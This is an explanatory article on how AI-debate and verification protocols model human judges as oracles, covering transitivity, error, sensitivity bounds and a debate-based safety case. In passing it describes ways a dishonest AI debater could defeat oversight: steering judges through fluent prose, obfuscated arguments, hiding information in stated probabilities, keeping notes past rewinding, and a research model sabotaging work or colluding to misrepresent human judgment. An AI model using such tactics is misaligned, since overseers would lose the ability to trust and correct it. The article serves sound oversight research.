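# Which regularities in human judgment could verification protocols rely on?

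## What is a human oracle, and why does its structure matter?

A human oracle is a mathematical model of a person who answers questions. Computer scientists who study the supervision of AI systems use it in their proofs. A typical result is that a certain procedure will expose an AI system's false claims if the human participants answer short questions in a certain way. The model includes only what people answer and how often, not how they think. Whether real people answer as the proofs require is a question for psychology. Psychologists have studied regularities in judgment and choice for decades, mostly without considering AI.

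### Work that people cannot check

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. A person rates a model's output or picks the better of two, and training shifts the model toward outputs that people favour. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage, from the choice of training data to audits of the finished system, and that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgments.

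The method works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell whether it will run just by reading it. Cost can also be an obstacle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, imagine a model that drafts long legal contracts. A person could judge any one passage, but having someone read a whole contract carefully to produce a single training label would be far too expensive.

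Careful reading does not help with some tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to state the criteria, so a lack of clear criteria does not by itself make judgment unreliable. But when researchers must decide how much a set of safety experiments reveals about a future AI system, human approval is a poor sign of correctness, and a model trained on approval will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss.

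Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Most proposed solutions reduce a hard question to easier ones that people can answer reliably. For example, "Is this contract sound?" might be replaced with a question about each clause. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle bodies of evidence whose parts share hidden assumptions, because someone may judge each part correctly and still combine them wrongly.

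Debate is one way of doing the reduction. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum version in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The paper's example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

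The judge in this debate never examines everything relevant about climate, prices and jet lag. The argument for trusting the result is that Alice wanted to win, so she would have raised a stronger objection to Bali if there had been one. The single line of argument that strong opponents choose is therefore evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have had. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether that is true in a given setting.

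Debate can greatly reduce the human effort needed to check a computation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. In the paper's theorem, the final check is a lookup in a logic table, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the final check is instead a person's judgment, the verdict on the whole computation can depend on one human answer.

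### The oracle and black-box access

A human oracle is a function *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of possible answers, and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over *Y*. Each time someone asks the oracle a question *x*, the reply is one random draw from *H*(*x*).

Suppose a judge is asked which of two research reports, A or B, is better on rigour and clarity. For this question, *H*(*x*) might give A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A protocol that queries the judge once gets only "A" or "B", so estimating the probabilities requires repeated queries. *H* can also describe a pool of judges, in which case some of the randomness comes from which judge gets the question. Chen and colleagues use a simpler oracle that returns one fixed yes or no to each question, so their model cannot represent a judge whose answer to the same question varies.

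A protocol has *black-box access* to the oracle when it can ask questions and read the answers but has no information about how the answers are produced. This is a natural way to treat people, because nobody can write down a formula for "this passage of the contract is sound", and if such a formula existed, the person would not be needed. Complexity theorists say that a proof system *relativizes* when its guarantees hold for every oracle, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) follows this usage.

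This kind of guarantee is very attractive because it requires no assumptions about human psychology. But it ensures only that the protocol, a short procedure, reaches the same verdict as the long procedure of consulting the oracle on every sub-question. If the oracle is wrong about the sub-questions that matter, the protocol reproduces the mistake.

A verifier that knows nothing about the oracle also needs more queries, since the answer to one question then carries no information about the answer to any other. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol works for every computation and every oracle when a single AI system has to convince the verifier and has no opponent. Intuitively, if a conclusion depends on thousands of unrelated answers, and one wrong answer would overturn it, the verifier has to check them all.

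### Two kinds of error

How much judges' mistakes matter depends largely on whether they cancel out. *Random error* averages out over repeated answers. Suppose report A is better than report B, and the judge picks A with probability 0.7, erring only when concentration lapses. The majority of 25 independent answers will then be right about 98% of the time. *Systematic error* does not cancel, because it recurs in one judge's answers or is shared by many judges. If B is weaker but reads so smoothly that the judge picks it with probability 0.7, the majority of 25 answers will be wrong about 98% of the time, and collecting more answers will make a wrong majority even more likely.

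The arithmetic follows Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about majority votes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) cites the theorem in discussing debate and gives the same warning, that voting can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones and weakly bad judgments into worse ones. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a companion agenda to the one on cognitive science, describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges. To the extent that they are, asking the same judge again next week or asking a colleague helps little.

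In a debate, unlike in an ordinary survey, the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. They can't exploit random errors, but a debater who has learned that people overrate fluent prose can steer the argument toward a point where the judge will favor the more fluent side. The literature calls this *judge hacking*. An error rate measured on everyday questions may therefore greatly underestimate how often judges err on the questions that come up at the end of a debate between skilled opponents.

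### Four properties that would give the answers structure

Verification protocols can assume some regularity in how human answers to different questions are related. This assumes less than a complete theory of human judgment, but more than complete ignorance of it. Four candidate regularities are easiest to explain using the example of the judge of research reports.

Judgments are *transitive* if a judge who prefers report A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. They are *additive* if the judgment of a whole equals the sum of separate contributions from its parts. For example, if a report's overall score is a mark for rigour plus a mark for clarity, clearer prose adds as much to a sloppy report as to a careful one.

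*Context independence* means that the judgment of an item does not change with its surroundings. The judge's choice between reports A and B stays the same when a third report is added, when B is shown first, when the question is worded differently, or when the judge scores the reports instead of picking one. *Stability over time* means that the same judge, given the same two reports next month, gives the same answer, or at least gives each answer with the same probability as before. Because people waver, the other properties also need probabilistic versions.

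The first reason these properties matter is that a proof applies only to oracles that have the properties it assumes. In the holiday debate, for example, Irving and colleagues observe that two moves are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations. Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if there is any, so Alice can win only by naming the best. But if the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice names. This judge has no best destination, so Alice has no honest first move, and Bob's victory gives no information about where to go.

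Context independence matters because debaters choose the wording, order and comparisons that the judge sees. If these change the judge's answer, the debater who chooses them controls the answer, whatever the merits of the two reports. Stability matters because protocols that average repeated answers rely on the probabilities of those answers staying the same throughout the averaging. Developers who train a model to stand in for the judge in later debates also assume that these probabilities won't change.

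Structure also matters because it can reduce the judge's work. Suppose an AI system claims to have ranked ten reports as the judge would. Ten reports make 45 pairs, but if the judge's preferences are transitive, a verifier needs to ask the judge about only the nine neighbouring pairs, and the other 36 answers follow. Additivity helps in a similar way. If a long report's score is the sum of its chapters' scores, an AI system that overstates the total must also overstate the score of at least one chapter. An opponent can point to that chapter, and the judge needs to read only that chapter. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration in this way "works perfectly" when considerations combine by an operation as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right result in general.

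In a more extreme case, one of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses an oracle that is a polynomial of low degree, a function so regular that a limited number of its values determine all the others, much as two points determine a straight line. The verifier then needs only one query to the oracle, even without a second AI system to argue the other side. Their concrete example is a database, which a standard construction can convert into such a polynomial. People can't be converted this way, so any comparable regularity in human judgment must already exist.

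### Consistent judges and correct ones

A judge can have all four properties and still be wrong. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer report has all four but is useless for assessing rigour. This judge's preferences are transitive because lengths form an order, and additive because a report's length is the sum of its chapters' lengths. They also don't depend on context or on the date.

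A judge can also be inconsistent but well informed. A judge who picks the better report in 80% of pairs, with independent errors, will make circular choices in about 16% of triples, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asking each question repeatedly would still reveal much of what this judge knows about the reports. Consistency and correctness are therefore separate properties, and testing them requires different experiments.

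Irving and Askell made the early case for running such experiments. They argued that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow arguments and give up a bias once it is exposed would reach better answers than anyone could unaided, but debaters would learn to tell flattering falsehoods if the judge welcomed them. They suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called this only an intuition and did not know whether people are above it. Because AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. They wanted to know whether good judges can be identified or trained, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another.

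Their informal trials showed how easily errors arise. In a debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout mistook the liar for the honest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

Language models can now do the debating. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements did not improve accuracy. Initial accuracy was below chance partly by design, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about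 the topic. Even after the debate, the judges chose wrongly more than four times in ten, on questions that required no long chain of reasoning.

Experiments like this one need an answer key, but Irving and Askell note that people want debate for questions without one, because developers can train directly on another source of truth where it exists. Consistency is easier to test. An experimenter can have the same judge compare three reports in pairs and check for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, without knowing which report is best. The test therefore works on the kind of material the protocols are meant for. Psychologists have long run such tests, mainly on simpler material than AI output. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list some of the distortions found in this research, including preferences that shift when an irrelevant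 option appears, and note that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text.

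## What do debate protocols assume about the people who judge?

The proof that a debate protocol works depends on conditions about the judge, who answers the final questions, and about the argument that connects those answers to a conclusion. Debaters can look for a better argument, but they can't change the judge.

### Debate with a judge whose answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates about long computations that consult human judgment, which is modeled as an oracle. A debate is *doubly efficient* when the honest debater does little more work than the computation itself takes and the verifier does far less. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a flaw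 is clear takes judgment, so each such decision is a query to the human oracle.

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, a person only needs to check the one step that Bob disputes. But raters disagree about flaws, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a second protocol for an oracle that answers randomly with fixed probabilities.

In this protocol, Alice claims that the computation outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. At each step Alice states a probability, for example 0.75 that a rater would find a clear flaw in a study. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether "flaw" is recorded. As long as at least one debater is honest, this happens with probability 0.75. The debate continues from the recorded answer.

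If Bob thinks a probability Alice stated is wrong, he aborts the debate at that step. The verifier then puts the question to many raters and compares Alice's number with the share of raters who see a flaw. If the two are close, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never aborts, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

Small misstatements could still add up. Alice might shade every probability by too little for Bob to prove, and over thousands of steps the shading could reverse the result. The theorem therefore covers only computations that are *K-Lipschitz*, which means that they amplify changes in the answer probabilities by less than a factor *K*. Write *M*ᴴ(*x*) for the output of computation *M* on input *x* when it consults oracle *H*. Then *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *H* if, for every other oracle *H′*,

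sup_x | Pr[*M*ᴴ(*x*) = 1] − Pr[*M*ᴴ′(*x*) = 1] | < *K* · sup_z | Pr[*H*(*z*) = 1] − Pr[*H′*(*z*) = 1] |.

The left side is the largest change in the chance of a "yes" over all inputs *x*. The right side is *K* times the largest change in an answer probability over all questions *z*.

If a computation outputs "yes" only when 100 separate questions all get a "yes", and each does so with probability 0.999, the output is "yes" about 90.5% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.998, the output is "yes" about 81.9% of the time. The output probability changes by about 86 times as much as the probability for each question, so *K* is at least 86. Every computation of *T* steps is *K*-Lipschitz for some *K* proportional to *T*. But the number of rater answers grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

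### Twenty million answers to one question

The printed protocol sets *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉ and has the verifier collect *r* = 192*d*² log 100 answers about the disputed step. Take *K* = 1, which is roughly the case of a computation that asks a single question and reports the answer. Then *d* = 150 and, with the natural logarithm that the proof uses,

*r* = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number is so large because the test has to detect a very small difference. Alice loses if her stated probability and the raters' share differ by 1/(4*d*), which is 1/600. To apply this test reliably, the verifier needs an estimate that has at least a 98% chance of being within 1/1200 of the true probability.

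The theorem gives the number of answers only up to a constant factor, and the constants are not optimised, so this figure does not predict how many answers a debate would need. Using Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, would alone reduce the figure to 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the main result in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* documents that version, which uses different constants, and they advise readers to trust those over the printed ones. Under any constants, high precision still requires many answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 920 answers are enough to estimate a probability to within five percentage points, but the proof needs it to within a twelfth of one point.

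The protocol works even if raters split evenly on a question, because Alice only has to predict how they split. But the proof assumes that each question has one answer probability, which stays the same when Alice states it, when Bob checks it and when the verifier samples it. If the share of raters who see a flaw rises from 0.750 to 0.753 between Alice's statement and the sampling, then with *K* = 1, an honest Alice who said 0.750 will almost certainly lose. The probability must also depend only on the text of the question, not on who asks it or what the raters have just read.

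The proof also needs repeated answers to be independent draws. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the same constants and state explicitly that responses are independent even when the same question is repeated. Independence matters because the proof relies on a Chernoff bound, which limits how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value. Even slight dependence invalidates the calculation. For example, the answers of any two raters might have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because a story in that week's news sways all of them a little. At a probability of 0.75, the standard deviation of the raters' share would then never fall below about 4.3 percentage points, or 26 times the tolerance of 1/600, however many raters the verifier asks.

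Answers from a pool of raters who each answer once are closer to independent than repeated answers from one person who remembers the earlier ones. The probability of getting a particular answer from the pool can be stable even if individual raters would change their answers when asked again. A protocol that relies on a single expert, however, needs that expert's own answers to be repeatable, and whether they are is an empirical question.

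The debaters need to know the probabilities too. In the proof, honest Alice samples the oracle herself. In training, she would have to predict the probabilities to within 1/1200 from what the model has learned about human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate how much AI systems know about people.

The protocol needs some tolerance because raters are noisy, but the tolerance also leaves Alice some freedom. Holland and colleagues show that she can pass the verifier information about an unrelated hypothesis by slightly biasing her stated probabilities, without hurting her chance of winning. The total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The oracle in the proof has no memory, so nothing in one debate can affect its answers in the next, but a human judge who reads the transcript may change their opinions.

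### The estimator's probabilities

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step in a form that people could judge, which may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of the same research, gives the example of a model that answers quickly using heuristics learned from an enormous body of text. A version of its argument with only steps that people could judge might be about as long as that text. The natural remedy is recursion, in which Alice gives a short argument, Bob disputes one claim, Alice expands only that claim, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge.

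Recursion lets a dishonest Alice exploit a weakness known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice says that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that some claim on her list is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so he loses if he must name the false claim to win.

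*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Alice claims an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims, and Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among them. Alice then says whether his earlier probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right, and chooses the sub-claim on which the debate continues. She gains points if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named. At the end, a person answers the last question, and Alice gains points if Bob's last estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

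Obfuscation no longer helps under these rules. If one of *q* sub-claims is false and nobody, including Alice, can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/*q*.

A dishonest Bob can use the same kind of doubt against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob says that the conclusion is false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 100. His probabilities are consistent with each other, and each is off by only 0.01, so Alice has almost nothing to point to. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority of 99 studies, and 66 support it, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. His estimate for at least one of them must then be off by at least 17/66, or about 0.26, which is an error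 Alice can point to.

The theorem therefore requires arguments with low sensitivity. A step of the argument meets this requirement for a number ρ if errors of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim can reverse the step's conclusion with probability at most ρε. The debate literature calls this "stability", but the term doesn't refer to whether a judge's answers are stable over time. The 2025 preprint defined it using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version uses the separate probability of each sub-claim. The preprint also proposed making arguments less sensitive by majority vote, but according to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, this method assumes that each sub-claim has independent pieces of evidence.

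Honest Alice needs low sensitivity to win, but Bob can stop a dishonest Alice without it. If every argument for a true claim is too sensitive, the protocol rejects the claim, even when both debaters know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but it makes the protocol useless for such claims. They suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

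### Fractional block sensitivity

Requiring low sensitivity is equivalent to limiting *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from complexity theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol based on this limit, in which Bob does not have to estimate anything.

Let *f* be the rule that combines the answers to *q* sub-claims into a conclusion, and let *z* be the list of answers that Alice gives. Call a set *B* of sub-claims *sensitive* if reversing her answers to all the sub-claims in *B* would reverse the conclusion. Now give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is the fractional block sensitivity:

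fbs_z(*f*) = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*.

Suppose a claim holds if a majority of *n* published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. To reverse the majority, at least *n*/6 of the papers she counts as supporting must not support it. Giving each paper she counts as supporting a weight of 6/*n* therefore gives every sensitive set a weight of at least 1, and the weights add up to (2*n*/3) × (6/*n*) = 4. If she counts 66 of 99 papers as supporting, the exact value is 66/17, or about 3.9.

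If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 papers is then a sensitive set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. For the same reason, the sensitivity is *q* when Alice argues that a claim is true because all *q* of its sub-claims are true. The sensitivity depends on her argument as well as the rule. If she argues that such a claim is false because one particular sub-claim fails, the sensitivity is 1, since Bob only has to check that sub-claim.

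The protocol sets a limit ρ on sensitivity in advance. At each level, Alice lists sub-claims and her answers to them, which must imply the conclusion she is defending. Bob computes the sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if it exceeds ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight *t*ᵢ, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After *d* levels, a person answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

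Suppose that Alice's top answer is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that she then loses with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), and the proof is short:

- Let *B* be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. *B* can't be empty, since correct answers to all the sub-claims would imply the correct conclusion, and hers is wrong.
- Reversing her answers on *B* makes them all correct, which also corrects the conclusion. So *B* is a sensitive set, and its weights add up to at least 1.
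- The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.
- Alice is now defending a wrong answer one level down, and the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, her answer contradicts the judge's with probability at least (1/ρ)^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice loses at least one debate in 64, so about 300 repetitions will expose her with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, checking all the final questions instead would take 99³ answers, or almost a million. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

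### Why black-box access sets a limit

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They treat Bob and the verifier as a single checker that sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims and can consult the human oracle *m* times. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every node, then for any checker strategy there is a set of final questions whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the top conclusion. The probability that the checker asks the oracle any question in that set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

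A second oracle differs from this one only on that set of questions. The correct conclusion changes, but the checker detects the difference with probability at most *m*/ρ^*d*. To reach the correct conclusion under each oracle with an error rate of at most ε, the checker needs *m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* consultations. For ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 10%, that is at least 52.

The bound counts Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the answers people give, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate. That protocol needs only one human answer when the oracle is deterministic, but Bob may have to go through all *q*^*d* final questions himself to find the one to dispute.

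The proof relies on black-box access when it introduces the second oracle. It assumes that a person could reverse their answers to an arbitrary set of questions and keep all their other answers the same. This may be impossible for a person with structured judgments. For example, if a judge with transitive preferences has ranked ten reports, reversing only the comparison between the best and the worst would create a cycle, so no transitive judge would answer that way. Regularities like this rule out some of the alternative oracles, so the lower bound need not hold.

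Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to relax the black-box assumption. Interactive proofs become much more powerful when the verifier can use the inner workings of the computation, but in debate the verifier would have to "read the code" of human judgment, which they consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker relaxation could help. Chen and colleagues' polynomial oracles are one relaxation. Their protocol for computations that tolerate some wrong answers keeps the black-box assumption, because it restricts only the computation and not the oracle.

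### Conditions on the argument and conditions on the judge

Low sensitivity is a property of arguments. Bob can compute an argument's sensitivity from Alice's list of sub-claims and the rule that combines them, without asking anyone. If it is high, Alice can respond by finding more evidence. A bound on *K* in doubly-efficient debate is also a condition on the argument, but it depends on the oracle's answer probabilities too.

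The theorems on prover-estimator debate and on the protocol of Li and colleagues assume that the judge is an oracle that gives each question one fixed yes-or-no answer. Doubly-efficient debate allows random answers but fixes their probabilities. All three proofs therefore need a question to have the same answer, or the same answer probability, wherever it comes up in the debate, which is a form of context independence and stability over time. They place no conditions on how the answers to different questions relate, so they do not assume that the judge is transitive or additive.

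A low-sensitivity argument does not make up for a judge who falls short of this standard. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice may lose as few as one debate in 64, or 1.6%. If the judge gets 1% of final answers wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates. Over 300 repetitions she will almost certainly lose at least one, so a rule that rejects her answer after a single loss would reject nearly every honest answer. Developers could put each final question to several people and take the majority, but this works only if their errors are independent. They could also tolerate some losses, but they would need to know how often the judge errs on the questions that Bob selects.

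Systematic error can also make a correct argument inadmissible. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but the judge always rejects ten of the 66. A majority of 56 remains, so consulting the judge on every paper would still give the right conclusion. But Alice loses if she vouches for one of those ten papers and Bob picks it. To be safe, she has to predict the judge's mistakes and vouch for only 56 papers. Seven errors would then be enough to overturn her majority, so the sensitivity of her argument rises from 3.9 to 56/7 = 8. Under a limit of 4, her argument is no longer admissible. An argument with low sensitivity can tolerate some systematic error, but the error reduces the margin that made it admissible.

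### Human input in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the system through debate, with prover-estimator debate as the intended protocol. One key assumption, "good human input", is that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

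The safety case divides this into two claims, because a model trained to imitate human judges would give the answers in most debates. The first is that the human answers have bounded systematic error relative to reality, and the second is that the model's answers have bounded systematic error relative to the human answers. The second claim could fail if the model deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but are unsure that an argument based on such tests would hold for a sufficiently capable model.

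One proposed test of the first claim is to run trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' answers with known solutions, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers could look for known biases but would miss any that nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be.

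Buhl and colleagues think random errors should average out over training. The payoffs in prover-estimator debate give some reason for doubt. When both debaters are honest, Alice's expected payoff in the proof is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), or 1/256 with ρ = 4 and three levels, but the final human answer can raise or lower her payoff by up to one point. Errors on a yes-or-no question always favor the wrong answer, so they don't cancel out. If Alice follows the honest strategy from the proof, a judge who errs 1% of the time lowers her payoff by 0.01 on average, more than twice what she would otherwise expect. She might avoid the loss by declaring Bob's last estimate about right, but the theorem doesn't cover a judge who makes errors.

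A debate could also fail because the judge sees too little of it. A debater could define a term differently in two sub-claims, so that each sub-claim is true but the conclusion is false. A judge who reads only the final question could not notice this. Showing the judge more of the debate would help, but it would also give the debaters more material with which to influence the answer.

The safety case offers no evidence yet that real arguments have low sensitivity. Buhl and colleagues also expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to establish. They restrict the system to research questions that involve no value judgments, where they think moral and emotional biases matter less, but they still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning. To improve human input, they suggest giving judges better tools, choosing carefully who judges and how many judges to use, and letting debaters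 block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

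## What could a protocol gain if judgments had a known structure?

An AI system can prove the result of a very long computation to a weak verifier, even without an opponent to point out its mistakes. The best-known methods fail when the computation consults a person, because they end with a question that nobody could ask a person. If human judgments followed known rules, a verifier might work out the answer to that question from answers that people can give.

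### A question that no judge can answer

Suppose a form describes research reports by ten features, such as rigour and clarity, each at one of four levels. The form allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 descriptions. Each level can be written as two bits, so each description is a string of 20 bits. Alice claims that a certain judge would approve exactly 300,000 of the descriptions. Bob does not take part this time, and the verifier can't ask the judge a million questions.

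A standard method, the *sum-check protocol*, represents the judge's answers by a polynomial *h*(*x*₁, …, *x*₂₀). At every string of bits, *h* equals 1 if the judge approves and 0 otherwise, but it is also defined for other values of the variables. The arithmetic uses a *finite field*, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for a large prime *p*, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by *p*.

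- Alice adds up *h* over all values of the bits *x*₂ to *x*₂₀, which leaves a formula in *x*₁ alone. The formula is a straight line, so two numbers describe it. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 300,000.
- The verifier picks a random number *r*₁. Alice must now defend the line's value at *r*₁, which is a claim about a sum over the 19 remaining bits.
- After 20 such rounds, one claim remains, about the value of *h* at the random point (*r*₁, …, *r*₂₀). The verifier checks this claim directly.

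If the true total is not 300,000, the true line fails the first check, so Alice has to send a false one. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random *r*₁ almost certainly leaves her with another false claim to defend. Her total chance of escaping detection over the 20 rounds is at most 20/*p*, which is negligible if *p* has 20 digits.

When a public formula defines the computation, the last check is easy. The verifier rewrites each "A and B" as *AB* and each "A or B" as 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*), then puts in the random numbers. But if *r*₁ is 48,213, the verifier would have to ask the judge about a report whose first binary digit is 48,213. The value exists as a mathematical quantity:

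*h*(*r*) = Σ_b *H*(*b*) · Π_i [*r*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − *r*ᵢ)(1 − *b*ᵢ)],

where *H*(*b*) is the judge's answer about description *b*. The sum runs over all 1,048,576 descriptions, so with an arbitrary judge, finding the value means asking about every one of them.

The same technique underlies IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Chen and colleagues point out that this theorem does not relativize, while the corresponding theorem about debate does. Debaters choose actual bits, so a person can read the final question in a debate. Chen and colleagues also quote the alignment team at UK AISI, which holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

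That rule of thumb suits a judge we know nothing about. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* notes that IP = PSPACE holds again if the parties can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. The obstacle is therefore the lack of this polynomial's values, which a judge whose judgments have enough structure might supply.

### Why one reversed answer is enough

Without such structure, no single-prover method can work for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for a random oracle, whose answers to different questions are random and independent. For every time limit *t*, some computation of *t* steps has no proof that a verifier can check with far fewer than *t* oracle queries. This holds even if Alice and the verifier exchange many messages, and even if the proof only has to withstand cheaters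 with limited computing power.

Suppose a computation asks an oracle 10,000 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even, but the verifier asks the oracle only 100 questions. To cheat, Alice picks one of the 10,000 questions at random, pretends its answer is reversed, and follows the strategy that would be honest if it were. The verifier has about a 1% chance of asking that question. Otherwise the exchange looks exactly like an honest proof of the opposite conclusion, so the verifier accepts a false claim almost as often as a true one.

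The cheat works only if the computation's result can depend on a single answer and the oracle could have given one different answer without changing any of the others. Chen and colleagues describe two protocols, each of which removes one of these conditions.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. For example, a majority vote over 10,000 passages of a contract tolerates 2% wrong answers if the vote is not close. In the simplest protocol that Chen and colleagues give for such computations, Alice lists every question with its answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that she cannot change an entry later. She then proves, without any human input, that the listed answers lead to the output she claims. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random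 and asks the oracle those questions.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, since fewer errors could not have changed the output. The chance that 2/ε checks all miss these errors is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 2%, the verifier needs 100 human answers, and 300 answers reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.2%. These numbers are the same whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million.

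Chen and colleagues also have a version that is secure against unlimited computing power, but its verifier's work grows with the length of the computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* avoids this growth because the verifier controls the machine that runs Alice. The verifier saves Alice's state once she has fixed her list, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Alice can't adapt one reply to another because she doesn't remember the earlier question. The guarantee fails if she can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

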